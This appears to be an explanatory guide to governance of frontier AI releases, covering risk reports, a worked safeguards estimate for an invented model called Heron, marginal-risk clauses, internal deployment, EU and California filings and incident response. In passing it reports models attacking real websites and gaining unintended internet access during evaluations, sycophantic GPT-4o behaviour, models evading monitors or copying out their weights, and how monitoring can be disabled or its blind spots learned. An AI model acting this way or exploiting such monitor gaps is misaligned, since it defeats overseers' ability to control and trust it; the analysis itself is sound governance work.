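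Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For smaller upgrades, it relies on the previous Risk Report and the system card, the technical document it publishes with a model. For example, Anthropic wrote that it held its judgment on Claude Fable 5.1's biological risk "with some uncertainty" and released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Keeping those safeguards was reasonable if they still worked on the new model, and a committee would need evidence that they did.

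Anthropic also explains in each Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The Code's test is only whether the risks are acceptable. Anthropic could therefore conclude that a large risk was worth taking and still be unable to proceed under Commitment 4. A committee at a company with both kinds of rule should decide the two questions separately.

Google uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Once a model has reached a critical capability level, Google makes it generally available only after a governance body finds the case adequate. Reviewers can attack the reasoning more easily because a safety case has to connect each piece of evidence to a claim, but the people who write the case will often want the release.

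Any of the three companies could appoint someone to argue against the release. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave its draft risk report to METR and to an internal Stress-Testing Team, let both read the passages it planned to redact, and revised the draft in response to their reviews. In August 2026 it also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the report, with access to Slack channels, internal documents and the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Mythos 5 was also one of the main models under assessment. A model with that much access may well find mistakes that people missed, but it shouldn't count as an independent reviewer of whether it is dangerous.

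### Heron's safeguards

Heron's developer has a filter that blocks suspicious requests and a monitoring system that looks for misuse and cuts off the accounts responsible. The developer expects 10,000 attempts a year to use Heron for cyberattacks and decided before testing to accept no more than 50 successes. The filter stops 98 per cent of attempts, leaving 200, and monitoring stops 90 per cent of those, leaving 20. All of Heron's numbers are invented. The product team asks the committee to recommend release because 20 is well under 50.

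The committee asks where the 90 per cent came from. The team had tested monitoring on a broad sample of misuse attempts, most of them clumsy. But monitoring only has to deal with the 200 attempts that beat the filter, and these are not a broad sample. Expected successes are

attempts × share that beats the filter × share *of those* that also evades monitoring.

The product team had used 10 per cent for the last term, the share of *all* attempts that evade monitoring. If people who beat the filter evade monitoring half the time, the result is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 100 successes, twice the limit.

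Monitoring can catch about 90 per cent of all attempts but only about half of those that pass the filter. Suppose 300 of 10,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who beat the filter 60 per cent of the time and evade monitoring 55 per cent of the time. The other 9,700 attempts beat the filter 0.2 per cent of the time and evade monitoring 9 per cent of the time. The filter stops 98 per cent of all attempts, and monitoring, tested on all of them, catches about 90 per cent. But skilled attackers make 180 of the roughly 200 attempts that pass the filter, and about 100 attempts get past both safeguards.

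Anthropic monitors its own models with a system that first flags suspicious behaviour and then removes false alarms. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but, in two of the cases tested, also discarded most of the real problems. He thinks this would probably be fine if the losses were random, because enough would remain for somebody to notice. If the losses follow a pattern, a model or a person could learn it.

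The committee only needs to know whether Heron's attackers evade monitoring less than a quarter of the time, since a quarter of 200 is 50, the limit. It can estimate the rate by asking testers who have beaten the filter to go on and try to evade monitoring. If 5 of 40 succeed, the estimate is 12.5 per cent, or 25 successes a year, but the 95 per cent interval reaches about 26 per cent, or 52 a year, which is over the limit. If 10 of 80 succeed, the top of the interval falls to about 22 per cent, or 43 a year, which is under it.

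Even then, real attackers may be better than the testers, and the 10,000 is a forecast. If twice as many people try, the central estimate rises from 25 to 50, leaving no margin. The count also treats every success as equally harmful, although people who can defeat two safeguards can probably do the most damage afterwards.

### The committee's options

The table assumes that people who beat the filter evade monitoring half the time. The effects of each option are invented too.

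| Option | Effect | Successes a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | None | 100 | Twice the limit |
| Strengthen the filter | It stops 99.5 per cent | 25 | It blocks more legitimate security work |
| Admit only vetted customers | Attempts fall to 2,000 | 20 | Fewer customers, and attackers may steal their accounts |
| Add human review of suspicious accounts | Reviewers catch 60 per cent of what the other safeguards miss | 40 | Some harm may happen before the review |
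| Test monitoring again, on people who have beaten the filter | A measured rate replaces the assumed one | Unknown until the test | Delay |
| Keep the model inside the company | No outside customers | None from customers | Staff use and theft of the weights remain risks |

Strengthening the filter can block legitimate work, even when it looks like the best option. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a public reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biological filters block enough harmless work for biologists to joke about them, and that competitors advertise being more permissive. He wants to keep the filters because Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A committee that asks for a stricter filter should therefore also ask how many legitimate users it will block, or it will probably face pressure to loosen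 the filter a month after launch.

Restricting access has worked in practice, but it can reduce a developer's lead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners, for cyber defence, until stronger safeguards were ready in June. He estimated that this probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's several-month lead. He was defending his company's record, but the delay did happen. In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards.

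The committee then has to check the partners. After its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. Heron's committee would want a similar rule before letting a vetted customer turn off the filter.

I expect a sensible committee to recommend releasing Heron to vetted customers now and running the monitoring test with 80 people before any wider release. The committee's record should give the limit of 50, the assumption that half of successful attackers evade monitoring, and the events that would bring Heron back for review, such as more than 2,000 misuse attempts in a year or a filter bypass that staff can't fix within a few days. At a company like OpenAI, an executive who wants an immediate general release can still overrule the committee, but would have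 to do so despite a written estimate of 100 successes.

### When rivals have already created the risk

A model adds less risk if attackers can already get the same help from another developer's model. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for taking this marginal risk into account.

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, provided that it finds the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

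Rivals' models can also affect the decision less openly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that step. The group could find a modest safeguard sufficient because a rival's model is already available, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements. The group's record should therefore show whether it would have reached the same conclusion with no rival model on the market.

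Anthropic's rule requires specific disclosures in its Risk Report if the company finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. In the report, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

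The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major. Presumably the chief executive and the officer do so first, although it is their own decision that would then need approval. The ratings don't help much either. Mowshowitz doubts that there is a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, and would have been inclined to call the risk from misalignment medium where Anthropic called it low. A company that rates its absolute risk as low doesn't need to argue from marginal risk, so a lenient rating also means that the directors don't have to approve the decision.

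The trust may not be able to challenge a technical comparison without help. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust's members included a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. They can require an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. They had not requested one for the August report, although METR reviewed part of it. Requesting an external review would be an obvious step before approving a decision that relied on marginal risk.

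#### The case for the clauses

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Amodei similarly argues that what he calls a race to the top is far more effective when the company leading it is at the frontier.

Honesty is another, and probably better, argument for dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic's 2025 policy publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels", but the policy also had an escape clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it do so when a competitor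 was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI concluded that invoking such a clause would tempt the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't, and that it was better to drop the promise and explain why.

Anthropic's rules can also require stronger safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it has a highly capable model and is ahead of everyone else, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the evidence about competitors that these promises depend on.

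#### The charge of a race downward

Critics worry that each company will use its rivals' weaker safeguards to excuse weakening its own. OpenAI's third condition limits this by requiring the company to stay more protective than its rival. But companies with the same clause could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, which would have no reason to improve.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because small increases add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an AI-enabled disaster is 10 per cent and that five developers each weaken a safeguard, adding one percentage point each time. Each can argue with some justification that its own change is not meaningful. Together they have raised the chance by half, to 15 per cent, and the next developer to apply the clause will use 15 per cent as its baseline.

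GovAI's writers feared that other companies would take Anthropic's policy change as permission to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports, as Anthropic had. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers mostly have to trust the company.

The collective problem is a real reason for directors to approve an exception, but a poor reason for staff to soften an assessment. A committee should first record the absolute risk, as if no competitor existed. If that risk is too high and the executives still want to proceed, the argument that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models should go to the directors in a separate paper. The paper should have an expiry date, because a rival may add safeguards or withdraw its model. In the EU,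 this argument may not be enough. A company can study competitors' models when it analyses systemic risk, but Measure 4.1 does not expressly permit it to accept a risk because others have already taken it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Employees often use a model months before customers do, and sometimes customers never get it. Inside the company, the model may have access to source code, training systems and the evaluations of its successors, so if it behaves badly it could do harm that it couldn't do through a chat window. The Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks covers internal use.

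The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns OpenAI's rule on large-scale internal use of High models. OpenAI's requirements are stricter for models that reach Critical. These need safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard. In 2025, Google extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its critical levels for AI research.

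Anthropic has described its internal approvals in more detail than other developers have. Its August 2026 report covered a model it called Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which staff use heavily to write software and automate engineering (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed the model before staff could use it widely, and at first limited it to places with better controls.

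The review was much shorter than the one before a public release. Mowshowitz reports that it consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, and that most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. He welcomed the review but suggested that the main assessment should perhaps come before wide internal use, since wide internal use may be the most dangerous stage. This would be difficult in practice because some of the best evidence comes from watching staff use the model.

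Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview before allowing its agents wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. Anthropic acknowledged that long-running, networked tasks were hard to test in so little time. The institute concludes that control should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, so that no approval lasts indefinitely.

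Repeated authorisation is reliable only if the monitoring that informs it is reliable. Anthropic's monitoring covers a large amount of internal use, and AI control researchers read about 50 transcripts a week by hand. But the monitoring excludes steps in which the model uses no tools, and it can be disabled in some simple ways. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. In evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and attacked real websites in three incidents before a retrospective review discovered this.

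An internal approval should name the teams that may use the model, the systems it may access and the share of its activity that people or software will check. It should lapse after a few weeks unless the committee renews it. The committee should also see evidence from the version that staff will use, even if only a few tests are ready in time.

Outsiders have limited means to enforce these commitments. Anthropic's voluntary policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. In his reply, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. An internal launch may therefore breach only the voluntary policy.

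### When approval came late or counted for little

The best-known case of a company bypassing a release committee is Microsoft's test of a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India in late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied using OpenAI's new model in it, then acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft regarded the test as a small trial. To cover such trials, a committee's rules need to define a release by who can use the model rather than by what the product team calls it.

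OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good results from automated evaluations and trials with small groups of users. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised that problems of this kind could in future block a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

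The case shows how easily a company can overlook an objection that has no score attached. It isn't evidence that the Safety Advisory Group failed, because excessive flattery is not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. A committee can guard against overlooking such objections by asking testers for a written view on whether to release the model and requiring whoever overrules them to respond to it.

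The 2026 cases concern weak evidence more than missing signatures. In February Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable model automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on non-public material, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion and had significant problems with analytical rigour. METR objected to the argument, which is different from finding that the risk was high. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so the review could improve only later decisions. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks for external comments within 30 days of sending reviewers a report, and is working towards having them before the board and trust complete their own review.

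A second problem was that some safeguards were not running. In August The Next Web reported that contractors had exchanged 133 million chats with Anthropic's models while the bioweapons filters were off. If Heron's filter were off for even a few hundred misuse attempts, the committee's estimate would be wrong, no matter how carefully it had tested the filter. So somebody outside the product team should confirm which users the filter covers and list every exemption, both before each approval and regularly afterwards.

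Executives who approve a model under pressure usually don't think they are breaking a rule. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a particular case seems harmless, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases". He accepts that a company may loosen a rule when it has good evidence, but thinks it should need much stronger evidence when a launch is waiting. A committee can apply this advice by not considering a change to its acceptance criteria at the same meeting as a model that would benefit from it.

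## Approving compliance documents and filings

Executives who approve a release also have to explain it to regulators, through EU and California filings that repeat the review committee's findings. Neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies who must approve each filing before it goes out. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a "confirmed" document as one that has the approvals the company's own procedures require. California requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices in their frameworks and then comply with what they wrote. A company can therefore choose its approvers, but must follow that choice once it has published it.

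### The documents and their deadlines

The last column of the table suggests an approver for each document, since the law leaves the choice open.

| Document | Deadline | Suggested approver |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework | Approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market; unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days of approval | Board committee |
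| Framework amendment | EU: to the AI Office within five business days of approval. California: published with a justification within 30 days, if material | Board committee, advised by the review committee |
| Framework assessment | EU: every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate or staff may not be following it. California: a review at least once a year | Board committee |
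| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the EU market | The executive who decides on release |
| Model Report update | Within five business days of approval; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The same executive |
| California transparency report | Before or at the same time as deployment | The same executive |
| California summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives the state in writing | The executive who approves internal use |

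Directors should approve the framework because executives have to work under it, and an executive who could amend it alone could loosen a rule just before a launch. The reports describe decisions that executives have already made, so those executives should sign the reports. The review committee should first check that each report matches the committee's own record.

Several EU deadlines run from the date the company approves the document, so a slow approval postpones the filing. The four-week limit prevents this for a first framework. For amendments, the Code requires updates without undue delay after an assessment but sets no number of days. A committee can limit the delay by setting a decision date whenever someone proposes a change.

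Suppose a company notifies the Commission about its first model above the EU threshold on 15 March 2027 and wants to launch on 20 April. It must approve its framework within four weeks of the notification, by 12 April, and at least two weeks before launch, by 6 April. If its directors next meet on 22 April, it will miss both deadlines. The compliance officer should therefore arrange the directors' meeting before sending the notification.

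The transparency report required by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) can be part of a system card. In it, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A release to vetted customers, like the one recommended for Heron, counts as deployment, but giving a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not.

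The summaries of risk from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Because the public can't catch mistakes in them, the review committee has more reason to read them closely.

The yearly assessment is the most awkward document to approve. The Code requires the company to list each time it failed to follow its framework, explain why, and plan remedies if it risks failing again. OpenAI uses the same framework for the EU and California, so an honest list written for the EU could be evidence of a violation in California. Its legal department also chooses the factors that shape the assessment. Internal auditors would be better placed to write the list, and the directors should see it before the lawyers edit it.

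### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed its plans. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework the following May. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied that framework's relevant parts to specific legal duties.

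One reason for using separate documents is that companies and legislators define the same terms differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while California's definition includes much smaller disasters. A single document would have to switch between the two meanings or apply rules meant for existential threats to these smaller disasters. Anthropic also wants to keep its policy short enough to focus on its central measures.

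The other reason is legal exposure, though the split gives a company only limited protection. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If Anthropic described a safeguard in its voluntary policy while knowing that staff had switched it off, it could break the law without breaching its compliance framework.

California also defines a "frontier AI framework" broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A lawyer could argue that a voluntary policy fits this definition, and that the developer must therefore comply with the policy too. Anthropic could point to a footnote in its policy that reserves the statutory meaning of catastrophic risk for separate compliance documents, but only a court could settle the question.

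### When the two documents differ

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why it matters which document contains a promise. The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint relied on a specific rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about safeguards against misalignment for models rated High in cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework, introduced three months later, has no such rule. OpenAI instead promises more generally not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The same complaint would be much harder to make under that wording.

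OpenAI may still have unintentionally included some of its own rules in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, so a regulator could argue that OpenAI must comply with the appendix, including the Safety Advisory Group's review of every covered launch. OpenAI's November statement that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group would then understate what it had promised.

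When a voluntary rule and a legal rule differ, a committee should apply the stricter one and note which document it comes from. If the voluntary rule is stricter, leadership may be able to depart from it without breaching the compliance framework, but should publish the departure so that the policy doesn't become misleading. If the legal rule is stricter, nobody in the company can waive it.

The committee should also review any amendment that moves a promise from the regulatory document to the voluntary one. Even if the wording stays the same, the Attorney General may no longer be able to enforce the promise.

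### How OpenAI amends its framework

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group proposes the fourth cyber tier that OpenAI would need if one of its models reached the third. The amendment would go through these steps:

1. The legal department consults the relevant staff and determines whether the framework needs the change to remain state of the art and adequate.
2. If the change is material, OpenAI presents it to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, "for oversight".
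3. Once the amendment has the approvals it needs, the AI Office gets access to the full version within five business days.
4. OpenAI publishes a changelog with the change and its justification within 30 days of the update.

OpenAI calls this its "update and approval process", but the published text doesn't specify who approves a change or whether the directors see it before it takes effect. The Safety and Security Committee could presumably refuse an amendment, since its approval right under the California memorandum covers safety and security. The Irish directors have no stated power to refuse one, although their company is responsible for compliance with the Code.

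OpenAI's framework doesn't define a "material" change, and neither does SB 53 (DLA Piper, 2025). If the legal department labels a change immaterial, OpenAI has not promised to show it to either board or to publish a justification. The Code requires a changelog entry for every update, material or not, and the full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include these entries.

OpenAI could fix this easily by letting the chair of the Safety Advisory Group also label a change material. The directors could get a quarterly list of the changes that nobody labeled material.

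### Anthropic's board vote

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, along with a record of the changes.

This is a better rule than OpenAI's. It names the approver, and each new version is public by the time it takes effect, whereas OpenAI may take up to 30 days to publish one. Its weakness is that only two people formally propose changes, while at OpenAI the security chief and the compliance officer can also do so. The trust is only consulted, but directors should take its views seriously because the trustees elect a majority of the board.

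Directors need time to consider what they are approving. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were small, but the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which determines when stronger protections apply. A board that sees a new version every month or so could easily start to treat them all as routine. Proposers could help by marking each change that loosens a rule and explaining it separately.

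The board vote applies to the voluntary policy. Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework lists what the document covers, including risk tiers, protection of model weights and incident response, but doesn't mention who approves changes to it. SB 53 requires the framework to describe internal governance, so outsiders can check there whether the same vote applies. If it doesn't, the directors might approve every change to the voluntary policy but none to the framework, which regulators can enforce more easily.

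### What the Model Report reveals

Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, a company must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting a model's systemic risks, including its safety margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The last item exposes the committee's work. The Code does not mention dissent, but if the chief executive overruled advisers who recommended a delay, an account that left this out would not describe how the company decided. Under Measure 10.1 the company must also keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk so that it can show them to the AI Office on request, and a regulator could compare those records with the account.

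The AI Office also gets much of the evidence. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with those of the fully elicited model, and describe at a high level how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It can redact only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

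Heron's committee has already written most of this. The developer can base the justification on the limit and assumptions in the committee's record, and the conditions are the events that would bring the model back for review. If one of those events happens, the developer must update the report.

When a company deliberately changes a model and puts the changed version on the market, the Code requires it to finish the updated risk assessment and report first. The committee should apply this rule to opening Heron to everyone. This case is harder because a product manager could argue that dropping the vetting doesn't change the model, so the paperwork can follow later. But the vetting kept the number of expected attacks under the limit, and the Code requires its terms to be interpreted by their purpose.

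### Late reports and routine updates

A company that can't finish its Model Report by launch may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. For a hypothetical launch on 20 April, the full report would be due by 11 May if there were no public holidays.

The interim report must contain everything required by Measure 7.2, along with any information about how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The company can therefore postpone its evaluation results and the description of its safeguards, but not its reasons for proceeding, which the committee needs to write up before the launch.

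After release, the company must update the report within a reasonable time if it has grounds to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what it has the means to do) are unchanged, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a reference model the Code accepts.

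OpenAI's framework words the first exception more broadly than the Code does. OpenAI will not consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. A model that became no more capable but evaded its monitors more often would need an update under the Code, but arguably not under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI does promise an update if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks has failed, which would cover a serious change in behaviour. For smaller changes, the committee should follow the Code's text.

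### Approving a promise the company may not keep

In California, a large developer can be liable for failing to publish a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a false or misleading statement, or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly.

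The amendments also added an exemption for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not cover broken promises. If a committee sincerely approves a promise to test every model each quarter and the testers miss a quarter, the company has still failed to comply with its framework. If it then publishes a report saying it followed the framework, it may also have made a false statement. It would struggle to defend that statement as reasonable if the committee's minutes included an engineer's warning about the missed test.

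Anthropic's evaluations in 2024, which were three days late, show how ordinary such failures are. No frontier law applied then, so the company could simply disclose the delay and revise its policy. Under a California compliance framework, the same delay would be a violation, though presumably a minor one.

Before approving a promise, the committee should ask who will carry it out and how long the work took last time. If the answers are uncertain, the company can promise a specific action and commit to publishing the reason whenever it falls short. Anthropic's voluntary policy similarly commits it either to keep its safeguards in line with its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy deviations. Outsiders can still check such a promise, and the company can keep it even when the work goes badly.

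Companies can also be sued over their safety promises under laws other than SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its public assurances about safety were deceptive. The state brought one claim under its Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change how OpenAI works. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

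A committee that reads only the compliance framework can miss the statements that cause the most trouble, so someone should check blog posts and launch announcements about safety against the committee's record before publication.

### Does legal exposure make promises vaguer?

Critics of California's SB 53 worry that careful lawyers will advise companies to promise little, because the state can fine a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The law lists topics a framework must address but does not set a required level of safety.

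OpenAI's behaviour gives the worry some support. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex partly by calling the wording of its own framework ambiguous. It had explained its intended meaning in the safety report released with the model, without first amending the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. In its legal defence, OpenAI also cited the Safety Advisory Group's judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

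The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Without a ruling, a company could conclude that an unclear rule is safer than a clear one. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published three months later, describes safeguards in much more general terms, but it also adds tiers for loss of control and a schedule for updating Model Reports.

Anthropic's record mostly points the other way. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and Mowshowitz wrote that flexibility was the new policy's fundamental design principle. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had moved its legal commitments into a separate document two months earlier, which left the voluntary policy less exposed. Its stated reason for dropping the promise also concerned competitors, not the law.

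Anthropic had also begun loosening its public rules before any such law existed. It feared breaking them even though nobody could fine it for doing so. After the late evaluations in 2024, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility".

Fines alone also probably do not explain the wording, because a $1 million penalty is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for the smallest company the duty covers, which has revenue of $500 million. Lawsuits and bad publicity are probably stronger reasons for caution, and they apply to voluntary policies as well.

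The evidence fits a narrower worry, that companies keep their most specific promises in the document that regulators find hardest to enforce. Legislators could set minimum standards, as the Code does by requiring measurable tiers. OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

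A committee can test each sentence in a draft framework by asking what evidence would show that the company had broken it. Almost any testing would satisfy "We conduct appropriate testing before deployment," so that sentence fails. A better commitment is "We test the version we will release, and the Safety Advisory Group sees the results before leadership decides," because a dated report could show that the company had broken it.

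## Acting after release and during incidents

A release decision depends on assumptions about what a model can do, who can use it and how well its safeguards work, and any of these can prove wrong within weeks. The developer then has to reopen the decision. If the model has contributed to harm, the developer may also have to restrict it and report to a regulator before the review committee can meet.

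### What reopens a decision

When doubts oblige a developer to update its Model Report under the Code, it must also repeat its full risk assessment, though it can keep the parts that are still appropriate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives three examples of what could raise such doubts: further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident.

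A coding assistant becomes more dangerous when a product team gives it a web browser, stored passwords and permission to work overnight, but the added risk is easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. The Code asks companies to run lighter, often automated tests at trigger points they choose beforehand, such as a change in who has access to the model or in the tools and permissions it has. A sensible trigger would be any change that lets a model act on systems it couldn't reach before.

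If researchers find a prompting method that adds several points to a new model's score, the scores of models already on the market are out of date too. The committee should then ask for new tests of any released model that fell just short of a risk tier.

Serious incidents and near misses (events that could easily have caused serious harm) can cast doubt on the whole framework. Samwald and colleagues include incidents involving "similar models" among the grounds for reassessing a framework, so another company's accident can count. On that reading, every signatory that was testing hacking agents in July 2026 should have checked its own framework after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

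An incident is also evidence of what a model can do, sometimes better evidence than a test. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's August post on the incident does not mention whether the Safety Advisory Group reclassified either of the two models involved.

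### Who may stop a model

According to the public summary of OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, response teams investigate and contain incidents, but OpenAI does not specify who may withdraw a model. Leadership decides on deployments under Appendix B, so it presumably decides on withdrawals too, and the directors' approval right should let them insist on one. A company also needs someone who can act faster than its leadership or directors.

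The power to stop a model should be widely shared, and the power to restart it should not. If an engineer stops a test unnecessarily, the company loses a few hours of work. A mistaken restart can put the company back where it was before the alarm, with less time to respond. A company could divide the powers like this:

| Decision | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Stop a test or suspend a customer's account | The security or safety responder on call |
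| Switch off a tool or limit the model to fewer customers | The committee's chair or the chief information security officer |
| Withdraw the model | The executive who approved its release, or the board committee |
| Send the first report to a regulator | The compliance officer |
| Restart the test or restore the model | The executive, after written advice from the review committee |

Anyone who can stop something, as well as the head of the testing team, should be able to call a committee meeting. The chair should not be able to refuse the request.

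Withdrawing a model without notice could cause another emergency if customers have built it into software that hospitals or banks use. Responders should therefore know beforehand which tools and customers they can cut off separately.

### Reporting deadlines

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly caused.

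| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

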